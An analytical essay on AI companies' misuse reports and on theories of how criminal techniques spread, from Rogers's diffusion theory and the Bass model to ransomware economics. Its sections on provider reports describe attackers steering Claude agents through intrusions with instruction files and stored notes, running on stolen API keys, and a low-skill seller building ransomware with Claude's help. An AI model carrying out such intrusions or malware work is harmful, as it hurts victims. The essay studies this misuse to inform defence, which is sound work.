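# What AI misuse reports reveal about how criminal techniques spread

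## What AI companies publish about misuse, and what it is used to claim

Companies that run large AI models close the accounts of people who use them for crime, espionage, fraud or covert propaganda, and several publish what they find. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began doing so in February 2024. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Google, the maker of Gemini, issue similar reports. Microsoft writes about attackers' use of AI as a supplier of software and security products. In a *provider threat report*, an AI company describes misuse of its own models that it detected and stopped. *Ban data* are the records of accounts that a provider closed for breaking its usage rules, and any figures computed from those records.

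These publications are among the few public records of offenders using AI, so they carry weight in a wider debate about whether techniques that skilled, well-funded attackers develop with AI later spread to ordinary offenders. A technique here is a particular way of carrying out one step of an offence.

### What a provider can see

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, is a good example of the evidence. The investigators could read the prompts, in which users writing in Simplified Chinese asked for English comments in the voice of ordinary Americans. They could match text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X. They saw the accounts connect through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. One group had uploaded a work report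 describing its aims and how it planned to avoid detection on social media. The investigators could also see which requests the model refused, including requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

AI providers can record more of an offender's activity when a model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of actions through other software, because both its commands and their results pass through the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) could therefore describe the instruction files that attackers wrote to steer Claude, the stored notes that carried target lists from one session to the next, and the commands that Claude ran inside victims' networks. Providers have a much less complete record when an offender asks a model for code and runs it on their own computer.

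AI companies see only part of an operation that misuses their models. Anthropic wrote that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Some of the work also happens before the first prompt. In a Russian-run propaganda operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, reused templates led Anthropic to conclude that the operators had done most of their planning offline. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that offenders may use different models at different points in one operation, in which case each provider sees only its own part.

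Account details can mislead, too. Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model and bill the key's owner, so all the activity appeared under the owners' names. Some of what a provider sees is also only what offenders choose to type, which may be untrue. When a criminal group wrote that it could control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, Anthropic reported this as the group's claim.

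### From detection to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company handles a misuse case. The first lead comes from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources. Investigators then work out from the activity what the user was doing and how, and try to identify the person or organisation behind it "where the evidence allows". Then they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers (automated filters that flag dangerous requests) and other safeguards, and share findings with governments, partners or the public "when relevant".

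Leads come from different sources. The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation, a fake think tank that called itself an "expert community". Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. If the operators had written the posts themselves, OpenAI might never have found the rest.

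Companies often cannot name who was behind the misuse they report. OpenAI found that one of the two Chinese groups used vocabulary typical of people in the public security system, but it could not establish which institution employed them. This limits claims about diffusion, the spread of a new technique through a population over time, because showing that a technique has moved from one kind of offender to another requires knowing which kind each offender is.

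A ban cuts off access to one company's model, but it doesn't end the offence, and banned users sometimes regain access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that the company had already acted against. In August 2026, OpenAI closed the accounts of a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

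### Case studies, ban data and counts

Three sorts of publication come out of this process, and they support different inferences.

Provider threat reports consist mostly of case studies, in which investigators describe who ran an operation and what the model did, and estimate its effect. Anthropic stated that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel activity it had identified. A case study can establish that a kind of misuse happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it is. Case studies in successive reports record what investigators found remarkable at each date.

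Aggregate analyses classify a whole set of banned accounts. The main example is Anthropic's summary of the activity of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Readers can use such an analysis to see what share of the banned accounts engaged in a given activity, but the people a provider catches may differ from those it misses.

Enforcement counts are the least detailed information AI companies publish about misuse. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and networks since the start of the year. A year later, the company gave a figure of over 40 since February 2024. These figures don't establish that misuse held steady at about twenty networks a year, because the later one covers networks that OpenAI had both disrupted and reported, and a network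 may be a couple of accounts or a large organisation. Such counts depend on how many investigators a company employs and what it decides to write up, as well as on how many offenders there are.

### Four publishers compared

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from intrusion and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic gives each group of attackers in the cyber cases a code number, and for many of them it lists internet addresses and other traces that defenders can search for in their logs. The company also tries to estimate *uplift*, or how much more an offender achieves with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. These estimates are the most ambitious part of the report and the least reliable, because nobody observed the same offenders doing the same job without Claude.

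OpenAI has moved towards shorter publications. Its reports of October 2025 and February 2026 gathered many cases, while those of June, August and October 2026 each cover one or two influence operations. The August report has separate headings for "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which is useful because it shows how small the model's part can be. The October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers, among other things, a sham research centre that Russian operatives used to influence opinion in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

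OpenAI's scam cases are more relevant to ordinary crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers used ChatGPT to produce messages that might be more engaging than traditional ones and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. This gain is modest and easy for others to copy.

Google draws on more kinds of evidence than the other two companies. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence of Gemini misuse, the group's own research and the casework of Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. The November edition covers misuse of both Gemini and tools that Google did not make. Google counters abuse of Gemini much as the other two companies do, with classifiers, protections inside the model and account closures. Because the trackers mix sources,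 only part of each is a provider threat report in the strict sense, and a reader has to check for each finding whether Google watched the offender use the model or reconstructed that use afterwards from the damage.

On the summary page of its Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) bases its authority on signals that its products collect from billions of users and millions of organisations, not on bans of AI accounts. It states that AI is lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities. It also says that familiar ways of gaining access, such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access) and impersonation, still work, while AI changes their speed, scale and personalisation. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that Microsoft's threat-intelligence staff published a separate report in March 2026 on how attackers, including North Korean ones, use AI through the stages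 of an attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI see offenders using their models, but often lose track of them before any victim appears. A defender such as Microsoft sees the attack when it arrives, and must usually infer from an email or a piece of malicious software whether a model was involved. Agreement between an AI company and a defender is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two AI companies, which tend to miss the same things.

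### Two statements that pull apart

OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and do not get new means of attack from the company's models. The full report gives the example of a Cambodian scam network that tried to make its existing routines quicker and less prone to error.

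Anthropic's summary eleven months later sounds like the opposite. In November 2025, the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, it wrote, that way of operating had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. It described this trend under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and attributed it partly to free, downloadable programs that reproduce much of the same *scaffolding*, the code and tools around a model that let it carry out many steps in sequence.

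The two statements differ partly because they were made at different times. OpenAI's came a month before Anthropic disclosed the campaign that Anthropic's statement takes as its starting point, and models improved a great deal in the following year. They also differ partly because Anthropic was writing about computer intrusion, while OpenAI was generalising about scams, propaganda and intrusion together.

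The companies largely agree, though, that the methods are not new. Anthropic wrote in the same report that no operation in it depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attacks used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. *Google: “The era of autonomous attacks has arrived”* (Mancini, 2026) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November 2026 that the attacks exploit unfixed flaws at greater speed and scale and need no "groundbreaking methods". The disagreement is over who can now use these methods, and how much of an attack one person can carry out.

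Anthropic's phrase "every class of actors we investigated" is accurate if there is just one case in each class, so it would hold whether one lone hacker in a thousand worked this way or nine in ten did. The offenders in the cases were not obviously ordinary, either. They included suspected affiliates of a well-known extortion collective and computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic would presumably reply that its lone hacktivist achieved what formerly took a team, and that Claude made the difference. That may well be right, but it concerns what an unusually motivated person can now do. The company's broader advice, to assume that these capabilities are available to anyone motivated to use them, is a sensible rule for defenders, but it is a forecast about what other people will be able to do.

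### The criminal baseline

The dispute needs a fixed idea of the ordinary case. The *criminal baseline* is what an ordinary offender, someone without unusual skill, money or contacts, can be expected to do. Anthropic used the same word when it wrote that AI capabilities "raise the baseline" for attackers.

The baseline can rise in two ways. More offenders may adopt an existing technique, as when scam crews that used to send clumsy messages start writing them with a model. Or each offender who uses AI may become able to do more, even if no one new adopts it. CyberInsider reported that a criminal in one of Google's cases used a set of cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. If a better model cut that to three hours, the criminal could do more without any technique having passed from one offender to another.

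Simple arithmetic shows why it matters which of these is happening. Suppose an offender without AI achieves an amount *b*, a share *p* of offenders use AI, and each user achieves an extra amount *g*. The average is then *b* + *p* × *g*, which rises if either *p* or *g* does. If *b* is 1 and one offender in a hundred adopts a technique that makes them a hundred times as productive, the average nearly doubles, to 1.99, while the other ninety-nine do exactly what they did before. Victims would notice the change, but the ordinary offender would be no more capable, and the baseline as defined here would not have moved.

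Case studies mainly provide evidence about *g* for the few offenders they describe. Estimating *p* requires counting both the offenders who use the technique and those who do not, and a provider has no record of people who never opened an account.

Three tools from criminology and security research help analysts learn more from the existing evidence. A crime script is a step-by-step account of an offence, from preparation to escape and profit, that analysts can use to identify which steps AI has changed. ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, gives attackers' goals and methods standard names and numbers, so analysts can compare cases from different reports. Diffusion models describe mathematically how the share of a population using something new grows over time. Analysts can use them to work out what the data should look like if a technique spreads from offender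 to offender.

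## Models of how criminal techniques spread

Gabriel Tarde, a French magistrate and criminologist of the late nineteenth century, argued in *The Laws of Imitation* that new behaviour spreads because people copy one another, and that they tend to copy those above them. The fear that ordinary criminals will pick up AI techniques from state hackers is a version of this idea. In the early 1960s Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who studied how farmers took up new practices, developed Tarde's idea into a general theory. He defined diffusion as the communication of an innovation through particular channels among the members of a social system. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) write in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* that criminologists have made little use of the theory, and have paid more attention to why people become offenders than to how offenders acquire new methods.

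### How one offender comes to adopt a technique

Rogers divided a person's decision to adopt an innovation into five stages. In the *knowledge* stage, they learn that it exists and how it works. In the *persuasion* stage, they form an opinion of it, often in conversation with peers. In the *decision* stage, they adopt or reject it, usually after trying it out. In the *implementation* stage, they put it to use. In the *confirmation* stage, they see whether it meets their expectations and either keep it, often after altering it to fit their needs, or give it up.

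An AI company usually cannot see the early stages. Suppose a fraudster hears from an associate that a chatbot can write convincing messages in German and tries it on ten victims. The victims telephone, but the fraudster speaks no German and is about to drop the technique. If the company closes the account during this trial, its ban data will count the fraudster as an offender who uses AI to write scam messages, although in Rogers's terms the fraudster was going to reject the technique. The opposite error is also possible, because someone banned early by one company may go on to adopt the technique with another company's model.

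In Rogers's theory, how fast people adopt an innovation depends partly on how they perceive five of its attributes. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what they do now. Compatibility is how well it fits their needs and values, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is how easily they can experiment with it, and observability is how easily they can see it working for others.

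By these criteria, AI-written scam messages should spread quickly. They save time, fit into scammers' existing routines, and can be tried by anyone who types a few requests. Using a model to carry out a whole intrusion should spread more slowly, because it takes skill to set up and an attacker who has managed it has good reason to keep quiet. The free scaffolding programs that Anthropic described make this technique simpler and easier to try. The five attributes help explain such differences, but they don't show how fast a technique will spread, and it is easy to find a favourable attribute in anything that has already caught on.

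### Why the adopter percentages are conventions

The best-known part of the theory sorts people by how early they adopt. Rogers (1958) proposed it in *Categorising the Adopters of Agricultural Practices* as a way to classify farmers. The first 2.5% of adopters are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the next 34% are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards.

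The percentages come from the shape of the bell curve, not from a survey. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a normal distribution and divided it at the average date, at one and two standard deviations before the average, and at one standard deviation after it. In any normal distribution, about 34% of cases fall within one standard deviation before the average, about 13.6% in the next standard deviation out, and about 2.3% beyond that. Rounding gives the familiar figures. Rogers also chose where to divide the curve, splitting the early tail into two categories and leaving the late tail as one.

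In 1990, the marketing scholars Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava questioned whether the adoption of all new products follows a normal curve. They also objected that Rogers gave no empirical or analytical reason why his adopter categories should be the same size for every innovation. Chamala, van den Ban and Roling called the scheme "somewhat arbitrary", but recorded Rogers's defence that the categories are ideal types and that using the same ones makes studies easier to compare.

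Dividing adopters into categories, with the first 2.5% called innovators, is a reasonable way to describe diffusion that has finished, but it doesn't help much with a technique that is still spreading. The categories are percentages of everyone who ever adopts, so nobody can say who the innovators were until the spread has stopped. If a technique dies out after forty offenders have taken it up, strictly speaking only one of them was an innovator. Dupont and colleagues concluded from forum discussions that criminal expertise in AI was limited to a small core of innovators in the first half of 2025. Readers may take this label to mean that the other 97.5% of adopters will follow, but Dupont and colleagues describe the percentages as indicative only and say it is too early to predict how steep the adoption curve will be.

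### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, replaced the fixed categories with two rates. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass assumed that the time at which a person first buys a product depends on how many others have already bought it, and tested the resulting model on eleven products. The model is a single equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and 1 − F is the share that has not. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising or news, which acts on everyone who has yet to adopt, however many others have done so. The coefficient q measures imitation, and because it is multiplied by F, its effect grows as more people adopt. (The p here has a different meaning from the p in the arithmetic of the criminal baseline, where it stood for the share of offenders using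 AI.)

The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives the solution for a population in which nobody has adopted at the start:

F(t) = p(E − 1) / (pE + q), where E = e^((p + q)t)

New adoptions per period are highest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), provided that q is larger than p.

Marketing researchers have found average values of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year for consumer products. At these values, new users initially join at a rate of 3% of the population a year, all because of outside influence. Imitation overtakes outside influence when qF exceeds p, which happens when about 8% have adopted, shortly before the end of the second year. The rate of adoption peaks at ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.2 years, when 46% of the population has adopted and new users are joining at a rate of 11% of the population a year.

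Raising p while q stays at 0.38 changes the curve a good deal:

| p | Peak of new adoption | Adopted after 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | Adoptions due to outside influence, over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.2 periods | 4% | 33% | 81% | 21% |
| 0.10 | 2.8 periods | 11% | 68% | 96% | 41% |
| 0.40 | at the start | 38% | 96% | over 99% | 70% |

The last column follows from the equation, which implies that outside influence accounts for a share (p/q) × ln((p + q)/p) of all adopters over the whole course of adoption. With p at 0.03, the curve has the slow start and steep middle of Rogers's S. With p at 0.40, the curve has no S shape, because the rate of new adoption is highest on the first day and falls from then on. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) gives blockbuster films as an example of this pattern. A new AI model that reaches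 every offender at once would act more like a rise in p than a rise in q, so the two coefficients could help distinguish offenders copying one another from offenders all responding to a common shock.

An early peak is not a sign of strong imitation. Raising the Bass model's innovation coefficient, p, always brings the peak forward. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows that raising the imitation coefficient, q, does so only when q is already more than about 3.6 times p. Below that ratio, raising q delays the peak.

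An analyst needs a series of adoption figures to estimate the two coefficients. The usual method is to regress each period's sales on cumulative sales and their square, then calculate p, q and the size of the market from the three resulting numbers. The same chapter does this with 35 quarters of iPhone sales, almost nine years of data, and the fitted curve peaks at about the 36th quarter, just after the data end. Lilien and colleagues note that the model's coefficients are reliable only after several observations, by which time a company has already made its main investment decisions. Analysts of criminal AI use are in a much worse position, since they have no count of the offenders using a technique each quarter and don't know how many potential users there are.

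### What changes when the adopters are criminals

Some of the Bass model's assumptions fit the spread of consumer products, such as refrigerators, better than the spread of criminal techniques. Lilien and colleagues list several, including that everyone can come into contact with everyone else, that imitation only encourages adoption, and that the strength of imitation stays constant over time.

Criminals do not mix freely. The most skilled gather in forums that vet new members, and some of the best methods may never reach a forum because, as Dupont and colleagues point out, offenders may keep valuable knowledge to themselves to stay ahead of competitors and avoid the police. If nobody can see a technique working, each user persuades few others, and q is low. In a 2011 study that Dupont and colleagues cite, Panas and Ninni found that personal communication had influenced 80% of the university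 students who took up illegal music downloading. Downloading music involved much less risk and secrecy than using a guarded intrusion method, so the intrusion method may not spread from person to person in the same way.

Distrust has a similar effect. Someone who buys a criminal AI tool can't easily tell whether it works, and can't sue the seller if it doesn't. Many such tools were worth little or were scams, and Dupont and colleagues think this discouraged wider adoption. But criminals still cooperate on a large scale. Lusthaus (2025) describes a business with online marketplaces and firm-like groups, in which coders and managers work alongside street criminals. Examples include DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. A technique may therefore spread faster within a group than between groups.

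Offenders also have to weigh efficiency against security, a trade-off that criminologists associate with Morselli, Giguère and Petit's (2007) work on criminal networks. More contacts and communication get a job done sooner but give the police more ways to find out about it. Choosing an AI model involves the same trade-off. The most capable models run on the computers of companies that can read the prompts, close the account and pass evidence to the police. An offender who downloads a model and runs it privately avoids that risk but gets weaker help. Offenders will judge a technique's relative advantage after allowing for the risk of arrest, so a cautious offender may sensibly reject a technique that works well.

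Rogers's followers wrote a great deal about *change agents*, people such as agricultural advisers who try to speed up adoption. Dupont and colleagues propose that criminologists add *change retardants*, anything that discourages or delays it. Their examples include contradictory information that leaves people unable to decide, rumours that damage the reputation of a technique's champions, fear of arrest or betrayal, established security habits that rule out untested technology, and publicity about failures. They suggest that the police could create retardants, for instance by flooding criminal markets with fake AI tools or planting stories about offenders whom AI had exposed.

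A change retardant would lower p or q in the Bass model. Some could make q negative, so that each new user discourages others from adopting. If p were 0.03 and q were −0.06, adoption would never get past half the population, because p + qF falls to zero when F, the share who have adopted, reaches 0.5. AI companies' reports could slow adoption by describing how investigators caught an offender, or speed it up by describing what the offender achieved.

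### From preconditions to saturation

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, start from a different question. They treat cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship and ask what allows a particular crime to get started, to grow and eventually to level off. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, set out their account in six stages:

1. Preconditions exist that make the crime possible.
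2. Offenders overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill or resources.
3. They compete to find pathways to scale, or ways of growing beyond the first experiments.
4. Bottlenecks hold some of these attempts back.
5. Defenders are absent, or their efforts fail.
6. Saturation, for instance through competition over resources, sets a hard limit to growth.

The history of ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, fits most of these stages. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, attributes ransomware's rise in the late 2010s to changes in business methods. Many of the technical elements had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Cryptocurrencies then gave criminals a reliable way to collect payment. Criminals found pathways to scale by moving from individuals to organisations that could afford larger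 ransoms, and by dividing the work among specialists. The Cl0p group seems to have run into a bottleneck when it used one software flaw to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once and had trouble managing them all. The last stage is hard to find here because the commentary treats the supply of potential victims as effectively unlimited.

An analyst who knows where the bottleneck is can better guess what AI will change. If ransomware groups already have more victims than they can handle, a model that finds more ways into companies will add little to their income, but one that picks out the most damaging files in a stolen database could add a lot. The RUSI commentary predicts that the first large effects of AI on ransomware will come from this kind of analysis of stolen data.

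Hughes and colleagues place the six stages within evolutionary economics, in which many small experiments compete and a few survive. They argue that selection is much harsher for criminals than for legitimate start-ups because criminals have no outside investors, good ideas spread poorly among them, and the police remove some who might have succeeded. In a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper about their paper, Anderson's team compared the money available to such a criminal business with that of "an ice-cream stall". A criminal who has to pay for experiments from last month's takings will often stay with a ready-made script that works.

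According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of software flaw and new attack methods come mostly from academics, security companies and government agencies, while criminals are good at adapting mature technology and working out how to profit from it. If they are right, techniques spread from outside the criminal population more than Tarde's model of imitation would suggest, and published research and commercial products matter more than the example of other offenders.

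### What a first case means

The two approaches differ most over what to expect after the first known case of a technique. In Rogers's scheme, the first criminal to have a model run an intrusion is an innovator, and most adopters will come later. In the evolutionary account, that criminal is more likely to be one of many people trying techniques that will not spread.

Past successes alone can't show whether Rogers was right, because a technique that survives harsh selection also produces an S-shaped curve. Lilien and colleagues warn of the same bias in marketing, where most of the data that forecasters use come from innovations that succeeded and little is known about the sales patterns of those that failed.

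The two accounts predict different patterns. If offenders mainly imitate one another, the number of new users should rise with the number of existing users, even in months when nothing else changes, and investigators should find traces that link later users to earlier ones, such as copied instruction files. If the evolutionary account is right, investigators should see many short-lived variants, long periods without growth, and sudden jumps when someone removes a bottleneck, for example by finding a safer way to launder the proceeds. Growth should also stop well short of the whole population once offenders begin to compete for the same resources.

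The RUSI commentary describes most cybercriminals as followers who change their methods only when the old ones stop making money. If that is right, their use of AI should rise soon after defenders close off a source of income, and a spectacular success by someone else should make little difference.

The best evidence would be a list of everything offenders tried, including what they gave up. An analyst could take every criminal use of AI documented in 2025 and check how many were still in use a year later, and by how many offenders. If most had disappeared, the evolutionary account would fit better, and if most had gained users, Rogers's would. Provider threat reports are poorly suited to this test because companies have little reason to write up failed experiments.

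The limited evidence from criminal forums tends to support the evolutionary account. Hughes et al. and Dupont et al. both found more scepticism about AI among offenders than a simple curve of rising adoption would predict. But much of this evidence predates the AI-run intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and offenders may have changed their minds since.

The evolutionary account is also the harder of the two to refute. Its six stages contain no numbers, and an analyst can explain any failure afterwards by naming a bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues suggest that their framework may help to predict which new crimes will succeed, but that requires naming the bottleneck in advance. The RUSI commentary comes close to this by forecasting that criminals are unlikely to adopt AI agents widely for ransomware unless their existing methods become much less profitable. The forecast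 would be wrong if such attacks became common while the older methods still paid well.

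## How techniques reach less skilled offenders

An offender can benefit from a technique by learning it from someone else, hiring a person who knows it, using a tool someone else built, or buying the finished result. The last three routes can give the offender the results of a skill they still lack. Criminologists and security researchers documented all these routes long before offenders had language models, and the older cases give some idea of how long a technique takes to spread.

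### Learning from other offenders

At least half of all offending involves more than one offender, according to the criminologist Marcus Felson (summarised in Cornish and Smith's 2003 *Introduction* to a collection on crime prevention). Felson proposed that accomplices find each other in "offender convergence settings", times and places where likely partners can meet without interference, assess each other and prepare to offend. A beginner who works beside a more experienced partner can learn by watching and asking questions.

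Hughes and colleagues compare the hacker communities of the 1990s to a craft, in which beginners used tools that others had made, often with little idea how they worked, and learned the skills over time. They argue that newcomers still value the companionship and shared identity as much as the knowledge, which is one reason they think commentators have overstated the role of chatbots as hacking instructors.

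The trade in stolen cars is an example of methods spreading among people who already had relevant skills. A thief who wants to sell a stolen car to an honest buyer has to make it pass for a legal one, and people in the trade kept finding new ways to do this. Tremblay, Talon and Hurley (2001), in *Bodyswitching and related adaptations in the resale of stolen vehicles*, used police investigations of resale networks to study the trade in one Canadian province between 1974 and 1992. They argued that many participants adopted one new method after another, and that together these methods sustained a rise in the number of stolen vehicles that owners never got back.

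A later article, *Jockeys and joyriders revisited*, describes these as occupational innovations that had spread across automobile workplaces, and examines how they affected young offenders. It predicted that where the resale trade was strong and stolen cars fetched more, young people would steal more cars for resale and fewer for joyrides. A workshop's technique for disguising stolen cars could change what a teenager does even if the teenager never learns it, because stealing a car to order doesn't require knowing how to disguise it.

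Cheque forgery shows that offenders can adopt part of a technique. According to Cornish and Smith, Lacoste and Tremblay broke cheque frauds into stages and identified the stages at which forgers innovated. They then compared more and less innovative forgers on their earnings per fraud and their success in avoiding arrest and conviction. A forger could change one stage and leave the rest as it was, so there would often be no simple answer to whether a given forger had "adopted" the new method.

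Some techniques don't last long enough to spread far. Tremblay (1986), in *Designing Crime*, used data from defrauded banks to examine a short-lived wave of credit card frauds in Montreal and Toronto. A Canadian bank had launched a cheque-guarantee programme in February 1978. The frauds depended on an opportunity the banks had created, and offenders who took up such a method late could find that it no longer worked.

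### Hiring specialists and buying results

Offenders who don't want to learn a technique can pay someone who already knows it. EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals, until police broke into its network in 2020. Hughes and colleagues use it as an example of how organised crime gets its technology. In their account, independent specialists adapt existing products and sell them to many groups, while established groups develop little of their own.

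Criminals who sold hacking tools gradually moved to selling services. Some customers of the early tools couldn't use them, so a second trade developed in helping them with setup. Eventually sellers made more money by offering the tool and the help together. This became *cybercrime-as-a-service*, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and labour to people who could not produce them. One group breaks into companies and sells the access, another rents out networks of infected computers, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill can run some of the automated steps.

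Hughes and colleagues describe a deskilling of criminal work. It displaced the older hacker ideal of mastering a system through experiment and left many workers bored and badly paid. The important skills for customers became knowing what to buy, what it should cost and whom to trust.

### Tools that get away from their makers

EternalBlue was an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it, for more than five years according to press accounts in 2017. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. Within about three weeks, criminals were using it to plant software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. WannaCry, a ransomware program, used it to spread around the world on 12 May, and NotPetya, a destructive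 program, used it on 27 June. Security researchers also added a version to Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing networks, which let people run the attack without understanding it.

The lag was therefore more than five years counting from the NSA's first use of the exploit, and three weeks counting from the leak. For most of the first period, criminals had nothing to copy. After the leak, everyone could get the exploit at once, which in the Bass model looks more like a jump in outside influence than growth in imitation. The most damaging early users were not ordinary criminals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

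Cobalt Strike took longer to reach criminals. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012 for testers whom companies pay to attack their networks. By 2016, a gang that stole from banks was basing its malware on it, and over the next few years it became a standard tool of ransomware groups. In 2023, Microsoft and Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order to help them take down illegal copies.

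Part of the difference is probably that the sellers of Cobalt Strike vetted their customers, so criminals had to steal or crack copies. Cobalt Strike also requires more of its users. EternalBlue did one job and could spread by itself from one computer to the next, while Cobalt Strike helps an intruder who is already inside a network to control it. Someone who has no way in, or doesn't know what to look for, gains little from owning a copy.

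### Why attackers keep methods that work

Offenders often don't adopt a new tool even when they could get one. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tries to explain why attacks on the web concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. It argues that mass attackers, who target large numbers of possibly low-value computers, seldom build their own exploits. They take them from a shared pool, for instance by buying them on underground markets, and move to the next one only when the old one is no longer profitable.

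In their model, an attacker earns money from every vulnerable computer, and the supply of such computers shrinks as owners install fixes. A new exploit has a large one-off cost, while an old one costs very little to keep in use. The best time to add the new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − δM/(λ + δ))

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the income from one infected computer, and λ is the rate at which owners fix the flaw. M is the number of extra computers the new exploit could reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Attackers wait longer when the exploit costs more relative to the income from one computer, and less time when it reaches more new computers.

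Because of the logarithm, a fall in cost shortens the wait by less than one might expect. Suppose C/r is 1,000 and the new exploit reaches hardly any extra computers. If AI made the exploit ten times cheaper, the wait would fall by a third, and if AI made it a hundred times cheaper, by two-thirds. Once the cost gets close to zero, the attacker has no economic reason to wait. After EternalBlue leaked, it was free and worked on a huge number of unpatched machines, so its rapid spread is consistent with the model.

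Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on records of attacks on more than a million computers running Symantec's security products, which they followed for up to three years. They measured the time between successive attacks on similar machines. In all four categories of software, the most common pattern was a repeat attack on the same flaw. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days.

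Allodi and Massacci (2015) estimated in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* that an exploit lasts two years before a new one replaces it. They found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on knowledge of the flaw. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that techniques spread mainly because offenders hear about them. An offender may know about a better method for a long time but keep using the old one because it still makes money.

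The two papers use the same Symantec data, from 2013 or earlier, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The data also record attacks on computers, not attackers' decisions. If one gang stopped using an old exploit and another started using a new one, the data would look the same as if a single gang had switched.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

Language models are a new, low-cost alternative to hired specialists and can teach, write code or fix a broken program on request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller based in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware. Anthropic found advertisements on several criminal forums, the earliest dated 17 January 2025, a little over two years after the release of ChatGPT. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost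 $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200.

The seller appeared unable to write the encryption, avoid detection or fix faults without Claude's help. Anthropic wrote that technical competence is now "outsourced rather than acquired". As the seller kept asking for additions, the product went from basic encryption to advanced ways of delivering the program to victims.

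A provider can see that a person asks for help, but has to guess what that person could do alone. In the same report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about how Windows works internally and still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Experienced programmers in ordinary jobs also rely heavily on Claude to write code. The evidence that the British seller lacked skill is therefore the kind of help they needed, which Anthropic could judge better than anyone else because it read the conversations. Anthropic's word "appear" is about as strong as this evidence allows.

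The evidence that the kits worked in criminals' hands is weaker. Anthropic's account covers the code, the prices and the advertisements, but not buyers, ransoms or victims. It shows that someone with little technical skill became a supplier, but not whether ransomware became more common as a result. Other sellers were already offering kits. Hughes and colleagues sketch two possible futures. In one, which they call *Vibercrime*, AI lets more low-skilled people into the business, and they produce a glut of poor products, full of security holes, that they don't understand themselves.

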